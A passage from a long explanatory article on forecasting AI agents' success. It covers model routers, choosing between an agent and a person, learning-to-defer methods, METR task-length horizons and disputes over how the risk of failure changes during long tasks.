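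The failure follows from how embeddings arrange queries. When the training data included every family, about 95% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours on RouterBench came from its own family. After the researchers removed the query's own family, most neighbours came from a single other family, usually one with a similar topic or format. This other family was rarely the best guide for choosing a model. For instance, a mathematics problem about medicine might retrieve medical trivia, for which a different model could be best.

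Replacing text embeddings with the activations of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised the nearest-neighbour router's score (success minus weighted cost, averaged over 13 price weights) from 0.66 to 0.70 on RouterBench and from 0.75 to 0.77 on SPROUT. With text embeddings, the router had done no better than always using the best single model for each price weight.

The activations mostly matched queries with the same answer format, so multiple-choice questions retrieved other multiple-choice questions. On RouterBench, most of the improvement came from better predictions of cost. A router can thus save money on unfamiliar tasks even if it does not make success more likely. The candidates in these tests were old models from the GPT-4 and GPT-4o generations, and each had answered every query only once.

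### A more hopeful result from activations

Varshney and colleagues report larger gains when the test queries resemble the training data. Their router combines the activations of open models in a small neural network that predicts the success of all the candidates at once. In a pool of 11 leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 10.9 points more accurate than the best single model.

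| | Best single model | Activation router | Best text-based router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 65.4% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 89.3% |
| Small models | 71.2% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 92.0% |
| Mixed models | 82.2% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 89.4% |

On the leading models, the router closed 45.6% of the gap to the oracle. The true share may be higher, since the oracle's accuracy includes some lucky answers. Activations from Qwen3.5-122B, a strong open model, predicted the success of all 11 candidates better than activations from any other model tested. This fits the earlier evidence that a strong outside model can often forecast success as well as the candidate itself.

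Activations account for only part of the 10.9 points. A text-based router gained 8.3 points on the same queries, and a nearest-neighbour router gained 5.8. These queries came from ten benchmarks that also appeared in the training data, so recognizing the type of question probably explains much of the improvement. In the mixed pool, which included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the activation router gained only 1.2 points. All the models in that pool were right on more than half of the queries, so a router had little room to improve the results.

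The activation router was also less accurate on some unfamiliar queries. After training on science and mathematics questions, it lost less than one point of accuracy on the humanities and social sciences. But when the researchers removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from the training data, accuracy on those questions fell by 11.4 points. In that test, the router's average AUC was 0.64, compared with at most 0.55 for the text-based routers. Reading activations could therefore help an engineer who has records from similar work, but she should not expect the same gain on much harder tasks.

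### Routers in commercial use

Routing is already part of some widely used products. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5 and HuggingChat Omni, a chat service from Hugging Face, as systems that route queries in real time. They also tested the automatic router of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. It was 24.7% less accurate than always using GPT-5, the best single model in their comparison.

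This is a poor result for a customer who wants the highest success rate, but it does not show that the router chose badly. OpenRouter set the list of candidate models, which differed from the researchers' list, and the researchers could not change it. A commercial router may also give price more weight than a particular customer would. A delegator considering one should compare it with the best single model on her own tasks, giving price the weight it has for her.

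### Routing tasks for agents

Most routing research uses questions that a model answers in a single response. Coding agents usually use the same model for every task, as *Triage* (2026) and *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) point out. Choosing a model is harder for agent tasks because two bug reports can look similar even when one is caused by a typo and the other by a problem that spans several modules.

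*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. It paired each of two cheap models with Gemini 3 Pro and ran all three in the same scaffold. The table gives each model's results on all 500 tasks.

| | Success rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 55.6% | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | $0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | $0.78 |

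Predictors that read only the task description had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.62 when predicting whether the cheap models would succeed on 100 held-out tasks, so some were no better than chance. Letting the cheap model work for a few turns before deciding gave a better balance of cost and success, and at some settings the combination solved slightly more tasks than Gemini alone. But predictions made after those turns still had an AUC of about 0.60, no higher than the best description-only predictor. With only 100 test tasks, some of the improvement may be due to chance.

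At these prices, an engineer may not need a router. Gemini costs about 74 cents more per task than DeepSeek and succeeds 8 percentage points more often. By the routing rule, Gemini is the better default whenever a success is worth at least about $9 more than a failure. An hour of her time is worth more than that, and a perfect router could save her at most 75 cents on a task. The savings matter much more to a company that runs thousands of small tasks a day, each worth only a few dollars.

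## Choosing between an agent and a person

The engineer's threshold of 0.81 assumes that a person would always complete the job, but people fail too. The skilled professionals in METR's original study succeeded in only about half of their attempts, excluding the very short tasks. A delegator choosing between an agent and a person therefore needs a success forecast for both.

Write *q* for the person's chance of success, and suppose that a person's failure costs as much as an agent's. With the costs used earlier, the person yields 100*q* − 60(1 − *q*) − 40 = 160*q* − 100 on average, and the agent yields 160*p* − 70. The agent is the better choice if *p* > *q* − 30/160, or about *q* − 0.19. For any costs, the rule is

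*p* > *q* − (*h* − *a*)/(*V* + *L*).

If *q* is 1, the threshold is 0.81, as before. If a colleague has a 90% chance of fixing the fault, the threshold falls to 0.71, and the agent, with a forecast of 72%, is narrowly the better choice. The threshold therefore depends on which colleague is free. It would be 0.79 for someone who wrote the authentication service and has a 98% chance, and 0.51 for a new hire with a 70% chance.

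A person's time is also limited. Suppose two faults are waiting and the engineer has time for only one. She has a 95% chance of fixing fault A, where the agent has 70%, and an 80% chance of fixing fault B, where the agent has 40%. She should take fault B and leave fault A to the agent, even though she is more likely to fix A, because she improves the chance of success by 40 percentage points on B and only 25 on A. A delegator with a long queue can get the same result from the formula by raising *h*, the price of the person's time, until the tasks left for the person fit into the day.

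### A team that beats both of its members

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used two groups of school mathematics problems in an experiment. People did better than ChatGPT 3.5 on problems that people find easy, and much worse than it did on problems that people find hard. The table applies these success rates to 50 problems of each kind.

| | Easy for people | Hard for people | Expected number solved out of 100 |
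|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78% | 23% | 50.5 |
| AI alone | 66% | 66% | 66 |
| Easy problems to the person, hard ones to the AI | 78% | 66% | 72 |

The team solves six more problems than the AI alone, all of them from the easy group, where the person is 12 points better. If a forecast overstates the AI's success on easy problems by more than 12 points, every problem goes to the AI and the gain disappears. On the hard problems, a forecast could be wrong by up to 43 points without changing the decision.

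Sorting problems into the wrong group also reduces the number the team solves. Each easy problem sent to the AI lowers the expected total by 0.12, and each hard problem sent to the person lowers it by 0.43. If the delegator misjudges a share *e* of each group, the team is expected to solve 72 − 27.5*e* problems. At *e* = 0.22, the team does no better than the AI alone.

The table also leaves out cost. At the engineer's prices, a person is worth the extra money only if they are at least 19 points better, so the AI would get the easy problems too. A mixed team is worthwhile only if the person has a large advantage on some recognizable group of tasks.

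### Learning to defer

A delegator who has records of both candidates can fit a rule for dividing the work. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this learning to defer. In the older method, rejection learning, a model pays a fixed penalty for each case it declines, so it declines whatever it is unsure about. Madras and colleagues replaced the penalty with the loss that the person taking over would incur on that case. Training then minimizes

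Σ[(1 − *s*_i) × (model's loss on case *i*) + *s*_i × (person's loss on case *i*)],

where *s*_i is 1 if the model passes case *i* to the person and 0 if it decides itself. The two methods are equivalent only if the person's loss is the same on every case. For example, a model may be bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should still decide.

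Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for classification, where the task is to choose the correct label. The case should go to the person if

(person's chance of being right) − (cost of asking) ≥ (model's chance of being right).

This is the engineer's rule again, with a cost of 0.19.

Mozannar and Sontag showed that it can be better to train the model and the deferral rule together than to train the model alone, separately estimate where the person is right, and compare the two. A model trained alone may sacrifice accuracy on its own cases to fit cases the person will handle. Suppose a classifier can only separate two labels with a straight line, and the person is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. If the classifier is trained alone, the line with the fewest errors overall may fit neither group. Joint training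 can disregard the classifier's errors on the larger group, so the line can fit the smaller group well.

To train both at once, they added "hand over to the person" to the list of possible labels and rewarded that choice whenever the person had been right. They could also give those cases less weight, so that the classifier learned more from the cases the person got wrong. In 200 simulated datasets with two groups, the joint method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the separate one (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1).

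The gain was smaller with more flexible models and plenty of data. On a standard set of images with a simulated expert, it averaged about 1 point. With only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% and separate training 62.3%, partly because the separate method had to train two networks. On offensive tweets, the two methods were about equally accurate. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that several later versions of this training method may not find a perfect division of labor even when one is possible with the models allowed. The paper develops methods for several experts that are guaranteed to find one in that case.

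An engineer who rents a model from its developer can't retrain it around her own strengths, so she misses most of the benefit of joint training. She can still fit a deferral rule to the agent if she has enough data. In the test closest to real human work, Mozannar and Sontag used crowdworkers' image labels. A typical worker was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time, with the classifier handling about half of the images. They needed the workers' labels for only 5,000 images and predicted the workers' mistakes on the other 50,000. Most teams have far fewer than 5,000 outcomes for tasks that take hours.

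### What a deferral rule cannot see

People are often worth asking because they know something the model doesn't. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this also limits how well a rule for when to ask them can work. If whether the person is better in a given case depends on information the rule doesn't have, the rule can only use the person's average performance.

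Suppose an agent fixes 80% of a certain kind of fault, both in code an engineer knows and in code she doesn't. The engineer fixes 95% of the faults in code she knows and 55% of the rest, and the two groups are the same size. Her average is 75%, so a rule based only on overall success rates gives every fault to the agent, and 80% get fixed. Giving her the faults in code she knows and the agent the rest would raise that to 87.5%. Some of the information needed to do this is easy to supply, such as a list of the files she has worked on.

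A person's reliability also changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that each handover tires the person and lowers their chance of success on later cases. After many handovers, its rule may give the AI a case that a rested person should have taken. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead base the rule on the person's recent successes and failures. Their rule adapted to changes in reliability better than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

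### How people forecast an AI's success

Most delegators have no fitted rule and rely on their own judgment, so any formal method has to improve on that judgment. An engineer choosing between herself and an agent knows which code she is familiar with and how tired she is. She forecasts the agent's performance less well, because she has to generalize from the few tasks she has seen it do.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize about a language model's abilities. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. Their changes were fairly predictable, and a small language model trained to forecast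 them reached an AUC of 0.81.

The researchers then used that small model to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared these expectations with the models' actual answers. The expectations fitted GPT-4 best for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a user who requires 99%. This was because people who had seen a correct answer became too confident about other questions. The differences at 99% were small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%, so an engineer with a threshold of 81% would probably not have been better off with a weaker model.

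Dreyfuss and Raux found that participants expected ChatGPT 3.5 to do worse on problems that people found hard, although it was no less accurate on those problems in their full set of 414. As the problems got harder for people, participants' forecasts for the AI fell about half as steeply as their forecasts for another person. Participants also lost more confidence in the AI when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

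This error persisted with practice. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, on problems from the two groups in the table above, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. They then divided a final batch of problems between the person and the AI. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants chose the best division and 34% gave the AI everything. When the same AI appeared as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Participants who saw the AI beat people on hard problems seem to have concluded that it must be better at easy ones too, which would follow if ability were a single number and the same problems were hard for everyone. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

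Expecting agents to struggle where people do is a better starting point for long tasks than it was for these mathematics problems, because agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how fast people learn. They gave 240 people ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with an AI scripted to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. For each result, they compared the change in a participant's estimate with the change that probability theory prescribes,

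(*f* − *m*)/(*n* + *t*).

Here *f* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *m* is the estimate before the result, *t* is the number of results so far, and *n* is the weight of the participant's initial opinion, counted in imagined earlier results. If someone starts at 70% with a weight of 10, the first failure should lower the estimate by 0.7/11, or 6.4 points. Participants changed their estimates by about half as much as they should have.

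They also carried opinions from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Some carry-over is reasonable outside the laboratory, because a model that is good at one kind of work is often good at others, but the success rates of these tasks were unrelated. Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves, so errors in either estimate affected their choices.

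A written tally of successes for each type of task would help with both problems, because it gives every result its full weight and keeps the types separate. Asking the model to explain itself seems to help much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

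### From single answers to long tasks

All these experiments concern short questions or single classifications. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Takes the Lead?* that work on learning to defer typically covers single predictions, whereas in a longer task the choice between agent and person can recur at every step.

The paper tested such repeated choices in small mazes, where an agent and a person each controlled a figure and either could reach the target. On each turn, the agent moved its own figure or passed the move to the person. GPT 5.6 Sol involved the person in 82.5% of its first decisions when the person's route was shorter by two moves, and never when the routes were equal or its own was shorter. Command R, a much weaker model that solved only 22% of the mazes alone, was not selective in this way. The people were four of the paper's authors, and no game lasted more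 than ten turns. The agent could see the whole maze and work out which route was shorter, while an agent facing a software fault has no comparable way to tell whether the engineer would do better.

A person and an agent are also hard to compare on a long task because they may receive different instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), professionals described giving an AI detailed steps and criteria, while they expected a human colleague to work out what they hadn't said. An agent's success rate on carefully specified tasks may therefore overstate its chances of succeeding with a two-line note that would be enough for a colleague. Using the agent also takes extra time to write the longer brief.

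In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) rated the written requests that developers had assigned to GitHub's coding agent on 32 criteria and trained a model to predict whether the project would accept the resulting code. Requests that depended on outside configuration, libraries or services had lower acceptance rates. An engineer can check for this before she delegates, though acceptance also depends on the reviewers. *Kolab* (2026) covers longer professional workflows and tests whether AI models can forecast if a person will adopt, modify or reject an agent's contribution. People often modify an agent's work, and a forecast of success or failure leaves that outcome out. How much worse it is than adopting the work unchanged depends on how much of the person's time the repair takes.

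## Why tasks of equal length differ in difficulty

An agent that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks might have a 50% chance on each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. In the first case, the best forecast is 50% for every task, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. In the second, a forecaster who could tell which tasks the agent solves would get a perfect score of 0.

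METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if every task in the mixed third were a coin toss, a forecaster who knew GPT-5's success rate on each task would have a Brier score of about 0.08 and an AUC of 0.94.

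Forecasts that accurate would change which tasks the engineer delegates. With the costs used earlier, a task done by a person is worth 60. Without such forecasts, she would give every two-hour task to a person, because GPT-5's average success rate is far below the 0.81 at which delegating breaks even. If she could recognize the third of these tasks that GPT-5 always solves, delegating each of them would be worth 90, and her average across all two-hour tasks would rise from 60 to 70.

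### How often repeated runs agree

"Every time" here means in all of about eight runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) points out that an agent that solves a task one time in ten still has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. Some of the tasks in METR's outer thirds therefore probably have success rates of 10% or 90% rather than 0% or 100%.

The same paper has evidence that most such tasks really are close to the extremes, at least for a weak agent. Its small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Modified versions of the agent then attempted each of the 83 eight more times and succeeded in 10 of 664 runs.

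Runs also agree more often than expected across METR's whole collection, 83% of the time instead of about 60%. The expected rate is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. In Nguyen and Fithian's fitted model, part of the extra agreement arises because some tasks are unusually hard or easy for every agent, and part because some tasks suit one agent better than another. Other agents' results can show which tasks are unusually hard or easy for every agent, but not which ones suit a particular agent.

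In the mixed group, where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, the outcome depends largely on chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied 515 such pairs of model and task. Successful runs on a task tend to use the same core set of tools, even across different models. The paper argues that many failures happen because a random choice during the run leads the agent away from those tools. Nobody can predict that choice before the agent starts.

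### How wide the spread is

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length by fitting a two-parameter IRT model to METR's results. In this model, a task's difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of the time a human needs, plus a random term for each task. For example, a ten-minute task that is unusually hard for AI might be as hard as a typical 50-minute task.

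One standard deviation of this random variation in difficulty is equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in task length, and two are equivalent to a 22-fold change. If the variation follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of one-hour tasks are as hard as typical tasks that take between 13 minutes and 4.7 hours, and the other third are easier or harder than that.

This spread makes the phrase "80% horizon" ambiguous. It could mean the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of tasks picked at random. To see why these differ, suppose that a third of the tasks of some length are typical, a third are one standard deviation easier and a third are one standard deviation harder, and that each standard deviation changes the odds of success tenfold.

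| Chance on a typical task | Chance on an easier task | Chance on a harder task | Average over all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| 80% | 98% | 29% | 69% |

When the chance of success is 50%, the effects of easier and harder tasks cancel out. When it is 80%, an easier task can raise it by only 18 percentage points, while a harder one lowers it by 51. The agent therefore needs shorter tasks to succeed on 80% of a random selection.

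In Moss's model, the 80% horizon is at least ten times longer for typical tasks than for random ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 21 minutes for typical tasks and 48 seconds for random tasks, while METR had published about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and overstate what models can do on random ones about tenfold.

### The dispute over random tasks

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original study, replied under Moss's post that METR's method comes closer to measuring the random-task horizon. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the points near one hour include both easy and hard one-hour tasks. This mixture flattens the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical-task horizon but doubted that it was the random-task horizon either.

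Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Kwa. Barry had built a similar Bayesian model and calculated random-task horizons too. For recent leading models, his were about twice as long as METR's 80% horizons, whereas Moss's were many times shorter. Barry suspected that the difference came from the human completion times, which METR has only estimated for many tasks. If a task recorded as taking one hour really takes three, it will look unusually hard for its length. Moss's model counts that error as part of the spread in difficulty, whereas Barry had kept the estimated times separate.

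In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry found that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the 4.7-fold spread overstates how much tasks of the same true length differ.

One of the note's alternatives to METR's formula also provides a fairly direct check on the dispute. This alternative, a local fit, estimates the success rate at each length from tasks of similar length and assumes no particular shape for the whole curve. It measures success on random tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the local fit gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes before any correction for noisy lengths, and METR's formula gives about 70. If METR's formula overstated the random-task horizon tenfold, these estimates would be far apart, so Kwa's account seems to be right.

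An engineer who knows only how long a job would take should use the random-task figure, because the job may be one of the harder ones of that length. This figure also allows for errors in estimated length, and her estimates are probably no more accurate than METR's. She should use the typical-task horizon only if she has some reason besides length to think the job is of ordinary difficulty for an agent.

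### How far the published horizons depend on the fit

The choice of curve matters more for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks that they fail. In the METR note, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

One cause is that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's formula treats success on such tasks as almost certain, so a few failures make the fitted curve much less steep. Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

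Errors in the human times have a similar effect. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because an overestimate is more likely than an underestimate to end up at the top of the list. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. Both figures are rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the 50% horizon.

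An engineer who wants a high chance of success can rely somewhat more on a leading model's 80% horizon than on its 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon is about an hour and there are plenty of tasks of that length. But both horizons come from the same formula. METR (2026) explained in January that this formula has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

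### A constant risk of failure

The distance between the two horizons has also served as evidence about why agents fail on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each further minute of work, with minutes measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves over a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

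*p* = 2^(−*t*/*H*).

*t* is again the time the task takes a person, and *H*, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord proposes that agents fail more often on longer tasks because a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. This model has one parameter per agent, where METR's has two, and Ord judged that it fitted METR's results about equally well. It predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds with probability *p* is ln *p*/ln 0.5 times its half-life (its 50% horizon). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

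METR's measurements did not quite match the first of these rules. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the predicted three. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the ratio was about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Liu and colleagues inferred human times from the difficulties in their IRT model and found a ratio of about three. In their results, leading models had 80% horizons of around 40 minutes and 50% horizons of about two hours.

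The constant-risk rule fitted people less well than agents. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, their success rate would fall to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also noted in a footnote that the risk could appear to fall when averaged over many people or tasks, even if it was constant in each case.

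### Ord's change of view

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the same data, the Weibull curve from survival analysis. With *H* as the 50% horizon, it can be written

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part will probably finish. If *k* is above 1, the risk rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had a lower risk overall, but their risk did not fall any faster during the task.

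This led Ord to write in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably do not have a constant risk after all. Ord was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself.

The table applies the three curves to GPT-5, using its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The Weibull curve also uses a *k* of 0.6, chosen for illustration.

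| | Half-life model | METR's formula | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance on a one-hour task | 74% | 66% | 66% |
| Chance on an eight-hour task | 9% | 26% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 7 seconds |

METR's formula and the Weibull curve nearly agree on tasks that take hours. Hamilton could not tell from the data which was better, because each fitted seven of the language models better than the other did. But their 99% horizons differ by a factor of four here, and Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a constant-risk curve with METR's formula on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves again gave almost the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size.

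More runs on the existing tasks would not be enough to measure a 99% horizon. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. A delegator whose work requires 99% reliability therefore cannot use any of these curves to set a limit on task length.

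### How a mixture imitates a falling risk

The possibility in Ord's footnote matters for interpreting curves like Hamilton's. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves cannot be used to tell whether the risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that the agent gets through each hour of work, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The risk of failure on any given task stays the same from hour to hour.

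| Length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |

The average risk falls from 40% in the first hour to 16% in the third, even though the risk of each task does not fall, because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then and the remaining successes come from the easy ones. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant risk but difficulty varied widely, and a Weibull fit gave a *k* of 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for any leading model.

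Zhao proves that when METR's formula gives an 80% horizon less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with constant, falling or rising risks. If the ratio is exactly a quarter, only falling risks are ruled out. GPT-5's original ratio is 0.18, so its curve is compatible with all three. Similarly, a Weibull fit sets only a lower limit on *k* within tasks, so a fitted value of 0.6 means that the true value is 0.6 or more.

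Repeated runs can help separate the explanations, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. If the risk of failure is constant during a task, two one-hour runs are as likely to both succeed as one two-hour run is to succeed, since the agent must get through two hours at the same risk either way. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 9% if it is hard, an average of 45%, which equals the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the risk fell during a task, the two-hour run would succeed more often than both one-hour runs would, and if the risk rose, it would succeed less often.

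Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling risk in any of the main analyses, but did find signs of a rising risk for the strongest models. These signs appeared in METR's original data for all five models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, and in the newer data for nine of ten. When Zhao limited the newer data to tasks that people had been timed on, the signs appeared for none of the ten.

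The agreement between runs also matters to someone who needs several successes in a row. In an analysis of METR's data cited by Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon. For an agent with GPT-5's slope, it would be nearly eight times shorter if tasks of equal length were all equally hard, and no shorter if the agent always succeeded or always failed on each task.

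### The same steps in a longer task

The comparison of one long run with two short ones assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account, that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones, and that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data are not enough to test the last assumption properly, because each task has only one length and the data include only how each run ended.

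Zhao therefore built a task that comes in different lengths. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies its current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. Every intermediate value can be checked, and a 24-step task is identical to the first half of a 48-step one. Zhao fixed the main tests in advance and ran four experiments, each on 100 new instances with eight runs at each length. The table shows how much less often a model got all the shared steps right when they belonged to a task twice as long.

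| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those steps were the whole task, and 573 of 800 did when another 24 steps followed. With the settings that Qwen's developers recommend, most of the additional failures occurred near the end of those first 24 steps. In the replication, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

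Longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause. They accounted for nearly all of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). With the lists held at full length, asking for more steps made little difference to Qwen3-8B but lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 11 points. Part of that drop may come from runs that gave no readable answer.

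The third assumption therefore failed on this task, which leaves two possible explanations for the signs of rising risk in METR's data. The risk may really rise as an agent works, or longer tasks may be harder from the first minute, perhaps because they come with more files and longer instructions. Zhao tested two small models on an artificial puzzle without tools, so the size of the effect on software work is unknown. But an agent also has more to search through when it makes a repair in a large codebase than when it makes the same repair in a small one.

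### Multiplying step success rates

A common way to forecast success on a long task is to estimate the chance of success at each step and multiply. If an agent gets 98% of steps right, its chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The calculation assumes that the 98% rate applies to every task, that a step is as hard in a long task as in a short one, and that any error is fatal.

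Multiplying the average per-step success rate underestimates success on long tasks when some tasks are harder than others. At 98% per step, this method predicts 36% success over 50 steps. If the 98% is an average of 99.5% on half the tasks and 96.5% on the other half, the overall success rate is 47%, because the agent still completes 78% of the easier tasks. The half-life model underestimates GPT-5's success on eight-hour tasks for the same reason.

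Multiplying the success rates of individual steps overestimates success on a long task if steps get harder as tasks get longer. In Zhao's pilot, 87% of runs completed the 24-step task, so multiplying would predict a success rate of at least 76% on 48 steps. Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of runs got all 48 steps right.

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will succeed more often than the product of its step success rates implies, and METR's success rates already include such recoveries. But a mistake can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps in models that do not reason before answering. Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate to the hundredth turn when it was allowed to reason.

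The engineer should base her forecast for a day-long job on results from whole tasks of similar length, rather than on success rates for its parts. Whole-task results already include the variation in difficulty, the added burden of a longer task and the agent's recoveries, and no single correction to the rates for parts accounts for all three. If she has only success rates for individual steps, they should at least come from runs as long as the full job.

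An engineer can also split the task in two. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate fell back to that of a short task. The engineer could likewise have the agent write a test that reproduces the authentication fault, check the test herself, and then start a new run for the repair. This works only if she can check the intermediate result, and checking it adds to the time she spends using the agent.

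## How much the forecasts know about the task itself

If an agent always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others, a useful forecast has to tell the two kinds apart. Several methods seem to do this well, with AUCs of about 0.8 on held-out tasks. But when the AUC is calculated over many agents, a method can score well just by identifying which agents are strong.

### An AUC of 0.80 without looking at the tasks

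Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and the strong agent solves 80 while the weak one solves 20. A forecaster who assumes every task is equally difficult will predict an 80% chance of success for each of the strong agent's runs and 20% for each of the weak agent's. The 100 successes and 100 failures form 10,000 pairs of one success and one failure.

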